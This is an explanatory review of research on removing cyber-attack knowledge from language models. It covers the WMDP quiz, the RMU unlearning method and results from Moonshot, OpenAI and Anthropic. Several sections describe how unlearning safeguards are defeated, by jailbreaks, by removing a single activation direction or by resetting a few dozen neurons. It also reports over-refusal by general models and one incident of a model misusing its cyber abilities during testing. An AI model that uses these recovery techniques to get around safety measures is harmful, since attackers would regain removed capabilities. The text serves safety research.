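# Whether removing cyber knowledge from AI models reduces their ability to carry out attacks

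## What is removed and how the result is measured

Language models learn about hacking and programming from the same public text, such as manuals, code repositories and accounts of old break-ins. A developer who wants a model to be less useful to attackers can remove this knowledge in two ways. Data removal means leaving chosen material out of the training text or training tasks, so that the model never learns it. Unlearning means further training or editing a finished model, with the aim of erasing the chosen knowledge and keeping the rest. Academic researchers mostly study unlearning because few of them control what goes into a large training run.

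Researchers usually judge the result with a quiz of four-option multiple-choice questions about hacking. If the model answers fewer correctly than before, the unlearning counts as a success. In a test of attack ability, the model runs as an agent that repeatedly issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, and the outcome is whether it breaks into the test system. A lower quiz score does not establish that the model will break into fewer systems, though that seems natural to expect.

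### The quiz

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become the standard quiz. The full Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) set has 3,668 four-option questions on biological, chemical and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The computer-security part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of a cyberattack, then wrote questions that such an attacker would run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

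| Part of WMDP-Cyber | What the questions cover | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background | General knowledge of the field | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about a target | 20 |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | Reading assembly code (283), reading functions (300), dissecting network packets (298), other topics (361) | 1,242 |
| Exploitation | Common software for launching exploits | 272 |
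| Post-exploitation | Common software for keeping control of a machine after the break-in | 182 |

More than three-fifths of the questions concern weaponization, the stage at which an attacker finds a flaw and builds something that exploits it. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because the stage is often the hardest part of an attack, and because people with much less skill can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it. The emphasis affects how to read the score, because 881 questions, or 44%, belong to the three categories in which the model has to make sense of code or network traffic. These questions require interpretation as well as recall, so a model may get them wrong after unlearning because it has lost a fact, or because it has become worse at reading anything that resembles attack code.

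The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. They cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can cover one of these without describing a weapon. Li and colleagues write that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. However, they write that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker.

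Their evidence for that second claim comes from biology. While building the quiz, they withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested a model on these questions before and after unlearning, and its accuracy closely matched its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public biology questions tracks accuracy on more hazardous ones. They ran no such check for cybersecurity. The private set was also multiple-choice, and they did not test whether an unlearned model could carry out an attack.

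The software shows the model each question without worked examples and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable. The model cannot write out its reasoning, run a command or try again. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter is correct. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that lower accuracy means stronger unlearning and the metric "reflects whether the model has truly forgotten". But Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that such benchmarks detect suppressed behaviour and do not certify that the knowledge has been removed. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still grades its method by quiz accuracy, and merges the biology and cyber scores into a single figure.

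### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alongside the quiz, and other methods are still usually compared with it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers work from. RMU corrupts these activations for some texts and protects them for others.

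RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the material to remove. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation" and "firmware extraction", had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about offensive hacking, and kept those that scored 9 or more. The retain set holds text on which the model's behavior should not change. The researchers first collected passages on operating systems, databases and web development for this set, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because similar text let the model relearn what it was losing. They used Wikitext instead, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

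Training begins with two copies of the model, one frozen and one open to change. The researchers pick a fairly early layer, $\ell$, and draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays the same throughout. They run a forget-set passage $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens through the changing copy and measure how far its activations at layer $\ell$ lie from a target point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where the constant $c$ sets how far out the target lies:

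$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the changing copy's activation for token $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages. Reducing this loss drags the activations for every token of hacking text towards the same arbitrary point. Next, both copies process a retain-set passage $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens, and a second loss measures how far apart their activations are:

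$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises the two together, with a constant $\alpha$ that sets how much the second one counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

For Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, the team used layer $\ell = 7$, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. The updates change only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. To remove biology and cyber knowledge at once, the team alternated between updates on the two subjects.

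The direction $\mathbf{u}$ has no meaning. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding, but further tests showed that a random direction worked just as well. The method works by making activations on hacking text so large that later layers cannot process them properly. Neither loss contains a question, an answer or any particular fact. RMU produces a model whose processing breaks down on text that resembles the forget set, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than erase it.

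*SHRED* (2026), which proposes a rival unlearning method, roughly checked how closely the quiz matches the forget set by searching the forget texts for each word of seven or more characters in the correct answers. At least one such word turned up for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cyber answers, and many of those matches were coincidences. The search would miss any answer that consists of a number or a short command, so the true overlap could be higher. Still, the result suggests that a good part of WMDP-Cyber draws on knowledge from outside the forget set. If RMU nevertheless pushes the score almost to chance, its effect must spread well beyond the passages it trained on.

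### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Two of its subjects, computer security and college computer science, are closely related to hacking. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU computer security | MMLU college computer science |
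|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 |

Random guessing gives a score of 25% on WMDP-Cyber. All three models ended within six points of that and lost at most two points on MMLU overall. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them lowered the WMDP-Cyber score only to 35.0%, and it also reduced the overall MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%.

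However, the overall MMLU score hides the main side effect. Computer security scores fell by 20 points in Zephyr-7B, 22 in Mixtral and 38 in Yi-34B. That part of the exam covers introductory material that a student or system administrator ought to know, so losing it hurts defenders too. College computer science scores barely changed in Zephyr-7B, dropped six points in Yi-34B and rose three in Mixtral. RMU therefore largely preserved general computing knowledge but did not separate attack knowledge from ordinary security knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because its Wikipedia articles give the method little indication of which security knowledge to keep. They suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted users such as security professionals.

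Newer methods reportedly do less of this damage. In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score to 25.3%, while its computer-security score rose from 65% to 68%. Their training adds a simulated attacker that perturbs the model's activations to revive the lost knowledge, and a penalty for updates in which forgetting and retaining conflict.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) got a similar score with a different method. On the same model, the WMDP-Cyber score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Their system compares each query with clusters of forget-set text. If the query is close enough to a cluster, the system rotates the model's activations away from that topic as the model runs; otherwise it leaves the model alone. The weights, the learned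 numbers that make up the model, never change. Turani and colleagues call this unlearning, but they also state that the forgotten content stays in the parameters, so their method falls outside the definition used here. Their result shows that a model can score close to chance even when nothing has been deleted from it.

### What a score near 25% means

A drop from 43.1% to 26.5% sounds like a loss of somewhat more than a third. That understates it, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the others. Its accuracy $a$ is then

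$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

For $a = 0.431$ this comes to about 24% of questions answered without guessing, and for $a = 0.265$ to about 2%. For Zephyr-7B, that is a drop from about 480 of the 1,987 questions to about 40. Even those 40 are doubtful, because blind guessing on this many questions can easily score a percentage point or two above or below 25%.

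As measured by the quiz, the removal was almost complete, but there was little to remove, because Zephyr-7B originally knew the answers to only a quarter of the questions. The larger models of 2024 did somewhat better. The same correction for guessing gives 33% for Yi-34B, 36% for Mixtral and 40% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whose uncorrected score was 55.3%. Yet both 2026 results above rest on Zephyr-7B, and *UnlearningSoup* uses it as well. Removing a little knowledge from a weak model provides limited evidence about how the same treatment would affect a strong one, which has more knowledge to lose and is better at working around the loss.

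The correction also assumes that a model has either full knowledge of an answer or none, but real models often have partial knowledge. A model that could always rule out two of the wrong options, and guessed between the other two, would score 50%, which the formula would convert to knowledge of a third of the answers. The values of $k$ are best read as a rough scale on which zero means "no better than guessing".

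Zero may not even be the right target. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions rated by hand, and 20 of them turned out to test nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file, another which tool compresses files. An ideal method would leave such knowledge in place. Easley and Farquhar were working with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that starts at 58%. If perfect unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 hazardous questions and left it at 58% on the 20 harmless ones, its score would be

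$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

They regard 30% as a cautious estimate because the harmless questions tend to be easy. A model that got all 20 harmless questions right would score 37%, which is also what Gemma scored after they applied their own method. The sample is small, and what counts as harmless is a matter of judgement. If the sample is representative, the harmless share of the full quiz could plausibly be between a tenth and a little under a quarter.

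The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which starts from a lower score, gives about 28%. Both 2026 results are lower, at 26.5% and 25.3%. By this estimate, both methods removed slightly too much, including some harmless knowledge, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the improved computer-security score that *AGTAO* reports. The lowest WMDP-Cyber score is not necessarily the best, though papers tend to rank methods as if it were.

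### Hands-on tests

A hands-on test gives the model a task in a controlled environment and checks what it achieved. The three main kinds of test differ in how much of an attack they include.

A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which a string of characters, the flag, is hidden inside a prepared system. The agent receives a file or a network address and some tools, and solves the task by breaking in and submitting the flag. The format comes from human competitions, and the difficulty ranges from beginners' puzzles to problems that take expert teams many hours. An agent can't guess a flag, so one that understands nothing scores zero, and the results don't need the correction for guessing described above. The format's weakness is that each task is designed to be solvable, usually with a single flaw and without the clutter of a real network.

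Exploit development is narrower and often harder. The agent gets a program with a known flaw, perhaps with a description of the flaw or an input that crashes the program, and has to write code that takes control of the program. The tester then runs the code. Some tests also give credit for partial progress, such as triggering the flaw without gaining control. This is the closest practical task to the weaponization questions that dominate WMDP-Cyber, but the agent has to produce a working exploit rather than recognise the correct statement among four. It can usually run a failed version, look at what went wrong and change it.

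A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many linked steps. The agent might have to get into one computer, find a password there, use it to get into a second computer, and so on until it reaches a protected database. Testers count the steps completed or check whether the agent reached the final goal. Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, though many lack the human defenders and background activity of a working company.

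No simple formula converts a quiz score into a rate of successful attacks, because success in a long attack also depends on whether the agent can retry failed steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and an agent gets each step right on half of its attempts. With one attempt per step, it completes the attack about once in a million runs. With up to five independent attempts per step, it completes the attack in 53% of runs, even though it starts with the same knowledge. A missing fact can therefore end the attack when a mistake is final, but may only add a few commands when the agent can retry.

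## Four views of what a lower score means

People disagree on several points when they interpret a fall in quiz score, including whether a missing fact ends an attack or only adds a few commands. Some take the fall as evidence of a safer model. Others think it shows very little, because the knowledge may still be inside the model or easy to find outside it. The AI developers Moonshot and Anthropic have tried to limit their models' cyberattack ability during training. OpenAI has deliberately strengthened that ability in some models and restricts who may use them.

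### Unlearning makes a model less useful to attackers

The case for unlearning is that the usual safeguard, training a model to refuse harmful requests, leaves the knowledge in the model. Attackers can often extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusal. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning makes a model safer even if an attacker jailbreaks it, because the model no longer has the knowledge the attacker wants. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information From Language Model Weights?*, agree that real removal would give a stronger assurance than refusal, but doubt that existing methods achieve it.

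The argument also requires that attacks depend on the knowledge removed. Li and colleagues sort security knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general knowledge that the model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level consists of precursors such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. The highest includes the ability to attack a power grid. Li and colleagues propose removing the precursors so that the model cannot reach the highest level. A developer who does this doesn't need a list of every possible attack, since many attacks draw on the same precursors.

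They had in mind models that a company serves through its own interface, without giving users access to the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which could put hazardous knowledge back. However, the company can apply unlearning again to the customised model before serving it. Data removal can't remove what the customer adds, because it happens before the customer's training. For a hosted model, then, it may not matter much that a researcher with the weights could restore what the company removed.

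The case for unlearning looks strongest for unskilled attackers. Li and colleagues worry that coding assistants will make it easier for novices to attack, and so make attacks larger and more frequent. An expert who gets a bad answer from the model can do that step without help, but a novice has to find the answer elsewhere, recognise that it is right and adapt it to the target. If each bad answer delays novices, and a few make them give up, unlearning prevents some attacks even though it makes none impossible.

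This reasoning assumes that a person does the work and the model answers questions. When an agent carries out the attack, the agent has to find the missing knowledge, and the novice may never notice that anything was missing. The delay still matters if the agent runs out of time or money, but it no longer discourages the novice.

### A low score shows little

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ask whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or merely obscures it, as refusal training does. By their strict standard, unlearning has failed if even one technique recovers a significant part of the lost accuracy without teaching the model the answers again. The technique may leave the weights unchanged or retrain the model on text with little or no connection to the removed knowledge. If a model can answer hacking questions again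 after training on unrelated articles, it can't have learned the answers from those articles, so it must still have had them.

Deeb and Roger turn the same idea into a definition. They consider a question that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949 and a developer trained the same model there. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards give no clue as to which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after it and $Y$ for the answer,

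$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

A quiz can't establish whether knowledge has been removed from a model's weights, because it records only the model's outputs. Deeb and Roger say that such tests measure a model's propensity to use its knowledge. They also say the appropriate test depends on the threat. Asking the model directly shows how often it reveals the information in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to defeat the protection. Someone who is trying can use jailbreaks, and a developer can't rule them all out by testing, because a new one may work where earlier ones failed. They cite earlier work in which hand-crafted jailbreaks extracted harmful information from an RMU-treated model that had resisted many automated attacks.

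In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models unlearned for WMDP-Cyber and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) draws the same distinction for unlearning in general, between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

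Defenders of unlearning can reply that much of this work assumes the wrong attacker. Łucki and colleagues give their attacker full access to the weights, though they acknowledge that RMU was designed for attackers without it. They argue that this access shows what the weights still contain, and that open-weight models are becoming more powerful. Both reasons are sound, but someone who cares only about hosted models could accept nearly all of their findings and still favour unlearning, if prompts alone don't bring the knowledge back.

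A separate sceptical argument is that a model might still be able to carry out attacks even if unlearning deleted every targeted fact. An agent may be able to recover missing facts by reading the documentation on the machine it is using, searching the web, or running a program to see what happens. Much of an attack also consists of guessing where a flaw might be, testing the guess and working out why it failed. Programmers do much the same when they debug ordinary software, so a model could learn this skill from text that a forget set of hacking material would not include.

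Neither Łucki and colleagues nor Deeb and Roger test this second argument, because they measure whether models recover the quiz answers. Deeb and Roger note that some WMDP questions test skill, but they filtered these out because their method needs facts where knowing one doesn't help with another. Their evidence is therefore about whether facts remain hidden in a model, not about how much an attack depends on facts.

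### Removal belongs in training

If knowledge can survive unlearning, an alternative is never to teach it. Łucki and colleagues describe the ideal result of unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the target data. Data removal aims for the same result by leaving that data out of training from the start. Researchers have mostly objected to it on practical grounds. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the training text and repeat all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Łucki and colleagues think it nearly impossible to find all the dangerous material in that much text.

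Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, tried a more limited version in 2026, before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text used in mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

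K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as the earlier Kimi K3, so Moonshot avoided the practical objection because it did not have to repeat pretraining. But K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking, so Moonshot's removal is some way short of the ideal that Łucki and colleagues describe.

Moonshot also ran an exploit-development test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, and compared the released model's score with that of a checkpoint trained without the removal. Losing a fact lowers the score on such a test only if the agent needs it to develop the exploit, and any skill that survives the removal still counts toward the score. The test therefore addresses both sceptical arguments, at least for the tasks it includes.

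AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot claimed K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that capability should spread gradually. Moonshot also says that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. By this reasoning, it is acceptable to release a model that is quite good at hacking if defenders have had access to a better one for a while.

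Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets a stricter standard. The company, which also publishes model weights, considers it important, but not enough, to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It asked whether releasing its own models would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This comparison matters because a model could be weaker than several closed models and still be the best one that an attacker can run without anyone monitoring its use.

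Developers of open models have a particular reason to change the model itself. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The developer also loses most of its ability to monitor use or restrict access. But anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain them. When OpenAI assessed its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag tasks before judging it, assuming an attacker might do the same. By that standard, Moonshot's test of the released model is only a starting point, and how well the model attacks after someone has tried to restore the ability matters more.

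Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, has treated reduced ability as one safeguard among several. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it said it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber abilities. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and opened a verification programme for security professionals. It presented the launch as a step towards broadly releasing models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which is better at hacking.

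### Defenders need the same ability

The argument for controlling access instead of removing knowledge is that defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. They look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. They write exploits to learn which flaws are urgent, since many bugs are useless to an attacker. They also break into their own networks to test whether anyone notices. A model that has lost these abilities is less useful to defenders, while attackers may switch to another model. Li and colleagues concede that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity.

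OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how a company can act on this argument. OpenAI expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and wants trusted defenders to have strong models first. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the usual filters on cybersecurity requests. Red gives them models trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is meant to be better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits. Users must verify their identity, make legal attestations, and accept monitoring and limits on what they may do.

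OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", and its test results give some idea of how much. It tested how often models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The outer filters made almost no difference on these requests. The general model completed so few mainly because it was trained to refuse them.

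Security professionals have complained about this. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. In OpenAI's announcement, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, says that fewer unnecessary refusals let authorised researchers work with fewer interruptions and spend more time validating what they find. Atkinson is a customer OpenAI chose to quote, so his statement isn't independent evidence, but it is consistent with Axios' report.

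OpenAI and Atkinson object to refusals and filters, and neither argues against removing knowledge. Their complaint applies more strongly to removal, though, because a company can lift a filter for one customer but can't switch on an ability the model lacks. A company that hosts its models could avoid this problem by keeping the original for approved users, as Li and colleagues suggested, if it is willing to maintain both versions.

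That still leaves out defenders no company has approved, such as a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, some security experts and software developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use it. Fortune also notes that the decision gave one company unusual power over who gets such a capability. OpenAI has said it is still deciding which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict.

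A more basic objection is that access control may come too late. Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments can no longer confine AI's offensive abilities to benign users. Lawfare agrees, because open-weight models are now good enough to help with many kinds of attack. If so, vetting users keeps the best tools from attackers, but they can still use adequate ones. The objection applies equally to any single company removing cyber knowledge from its models.

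Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misusing its abilities without being asked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's testing. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the incident. This is an argument for removal even if no customer is malicious, because a model that never acquired an ability still lacks it when filters and identity checks are off.

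### What would decide between them

Both sides of the unlearning debate accept that anyone with the weights and enough hacking text can teach a model to hack again, and Łucki and colleagues call relearning through further training unavoidable. They disagree about how much effort this takes and whether it matters for models that nobody outside the company can retrain. The remaining disagreements concern six questions.

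1. Does unlearning delete facts or only hide them? If it deletes them, a low score means roughly what Li and colleagues take it to mean. If it hides them so well that only someone with the weights can get them back, unlearning still helps to protect hosted models. If an ordinary user can get them back with a well-written prompt, the sceptics are right even there.

2. How much retraining restores the ability? If it takes about as much as teaching a model that never had the knowledge, removal gives real protection even to open models. If a few unrelated examples are enough to undo unlearning, it gives open models almost none. Data removal would then be the better choice for them, provided that it holds up better under the same retraining.

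3. Can an agent replace missing facts with tools, web searches and documents? If it can, the quiz score is a poor guide to attack ability however thorough the unlearning was. If agents with all this help still get stuck where the facts are missing, that supports unlearning.

4. Does leaving cyber material out of training cause a large fall in hands-on tests while ordinary coding survives? A large fall would support Moonshot's approach. A small one would suggest that much of the ability comes from general programming skill or from earlier training. That would support the sceptics, and it would strengthen the case for controlling access.

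5. Can any method weaken attackers without weakening defenders about as much? If one can, developers have good reason to use it on the models they offer to everyone. If none can, the choice is between controlling access to a single capable model and keeping a weakened version for the public.

6. How far behind the restricted models are the ones that attackers can download? A long lag would favour access control, because vetted defenders would have time to fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. With a short lag, restrictions by one company would achieve little, and more would depend on whether the developers of open models can remove the ability before they publish the weights.

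## Whether the facts are gone or only hidden

A model may fail a question about hacking because unlearning has erased the fact from its weights, or because unlearning has blocked the model from expressing a fact the weights still hold. The difference matters to an attacker, who can recover a blocked fact by undoing the block, but can restore an erased fact only by teaching it to the model, which requires already knowing it.

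The quiz can't show whether the facts are gone or only hidden, because a correct answer depends on several steps. The model has to understand the question, recall the answer, match it to one of four options and give that option's letter the highest probability. A failure at any step pushes the score towards 25%, even if every fact survives. This happened with the model that Turani and colleagues brought close to chance without changing its weights.

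### Scoring the text of the answer

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied public checkpoints that other researchers had unlearned for WMDP-Cyber, to find out how each family of unlearning methods lowers the score and whether the facts remain. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the research by 新智元, reports that they examined 23 checkpoints and scored each in two ways.

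One was the usual test, in which the model picks a letter. For the other they took the lettered options away and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, one token at a time. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the total is

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

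The tester computes this kind of score for all four answers and sees which is highest. The model never has to match an answer to its letter, so if unlearning has disrupted only that step, the correct answer's text should still tend to score highest.

Some checkpoints scored close to 25% when tested on answer letters. But 14 of the 23 still ranked the text of the correct answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

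Even an intact model might not score much higher than "most." Zephyr-7B started at 44%, and by the guessing formula given earlier, about two-fifths of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Guessing correctly under one scoring method doesn't make a model more likely to be right under another. If the earlier correct answers came from the letter quiz, a Zephyr-7B that had lost nothing would therefore rank the right text first on only about 68% of those questions (the 58% it knew, plus a quarter of the rest). This estimate is rough because it again treats knowledge as all or nothing.

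By Deeb and Roger's definition, removal succeeds only if the weights contain no clue to the answer. If a model consistently prefers the right answer among four options, the fact has not been fully removed, unless general knowledge explains the preference. But the remaining information may not be useful to an attacker, because ranking four answers is easier than producing one. A model might prefer the right tool's name because it often appears near a word in the question, without being able to describe what the tool does.

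The other nine checkpoints did not pass 50%, but that alone doesn't show that their facts are gone, because a strong enough block could disrupt the text ranking as well as the letters. To check for that, Shone and Dunlap had to look inside the models.

### How a model can hold an answer back

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron in these models is a small unit that computes one number from the text so far, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text, which later layers read. According to 新智元, they found two mechanisms, a disturbance set off by cyber text and a suppression of the answer near the output.

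A checkpoint with the disturbance works normally on other subjects, but text about security scrambles its internal calculations, so the later layers receive corrupted input. Shone and Dunlap call such mechanisms "backdoor"-like because a model with a backdoor also behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. RMU is designed to do this by inflating the activations on hacking text. According to 新智元, the methods with the most impressive quiz scores belong to this group.

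*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 research note by Arditi and Chughtai, reports that RMU works mostly by flooding the model's running representation with "junk" in hazardous contexts. Removing the junk restored most of the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap found something similar in two other sets of checkpoints. In response to security questions, the models' activations all shifted in the same direction. The researchers removed only that shift from the checkpoints made with K-FADE and CUT (the first version of RMU was also called CUT). The share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%, 新智元 reports.

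This would be hard to explain if the facts were gone. The shift is the same for every question, so removing it can't give the model the information that one question's answer is a tool and another's is a line of code. The model must already have been able to work that out. The starting figures are also below half, so if they cover the same questions, these checkpoints were not among the 14 that passed the text test. In that case, some models that look empty by that test also contain hidden answers, and 14 is a lower bound.

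The suppression near the output is cruder. 新智元 names four methods that produce it:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to find the forget set less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the model for forget-set answers, measured against a reference copy.
- SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO without the reference copy.
- TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, aims for safeguards that survive later retraining.

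In these checkpoints, the right answer seems to form partway through the model's layers, and the final layers then suppress it. The suppression comes from a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text. After unlearning, they fired 3 to 50 times as strongly, or up to several hundred times as strongly with TAR.

In several of the checkpoints, Shone and Dunlap reset a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the removal of the shared shift, because the reset restores values from the original model, which might carry a little of the lost knowledge.

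The number of neurons makes that explanation unlikely. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the same two researchers measured how widely a model spreads a single fact, and found that making the model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 reports that it took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons would barely be enough for one fact, let alone a range of unrelated ones, but they are enough for a switch.

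The companion experiments also suggest what a real gap in a model's knowledge looks like. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another great Latin American writer who fits the remaining clues, rather than falling silent or producing nonsense. If unlearning had really erased the facts, one would expect plausible but wrong answers like this. But in most of the unlearned checkpoints, the model's preferred answer to most questions hadn't changed.

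The findings also suggest why erasure is difficult. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a small Llama model that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the fact about hacking would also damage the one about the Bible. Training that only has to make hacking text less likely can avoid this damage by leaving such neurons alone and adding a block elsewhere. This is a guess about why blocks appear so often, but it fits their findings.

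### What unrelated training reveals

Two years earlier, Łucki and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion without tracing individual facts. They took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and made two more versions themselves, one with NPO and one with a common form of refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a hazardous answer. The refusal-trained version served as the comparison, because if unlearning removes knowledge, it should be much harder to reverse than refusal training.

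The main results are for the biology quiz, because Zephyr-7B loses only about 16 points on the cyber quiz and so small a gap makes the recovery figures noisy. Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on biology before any protection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after protection, first with no attempt at recovery and then with several.

| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
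| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading the answer from the middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Putting machine-optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing one direction at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
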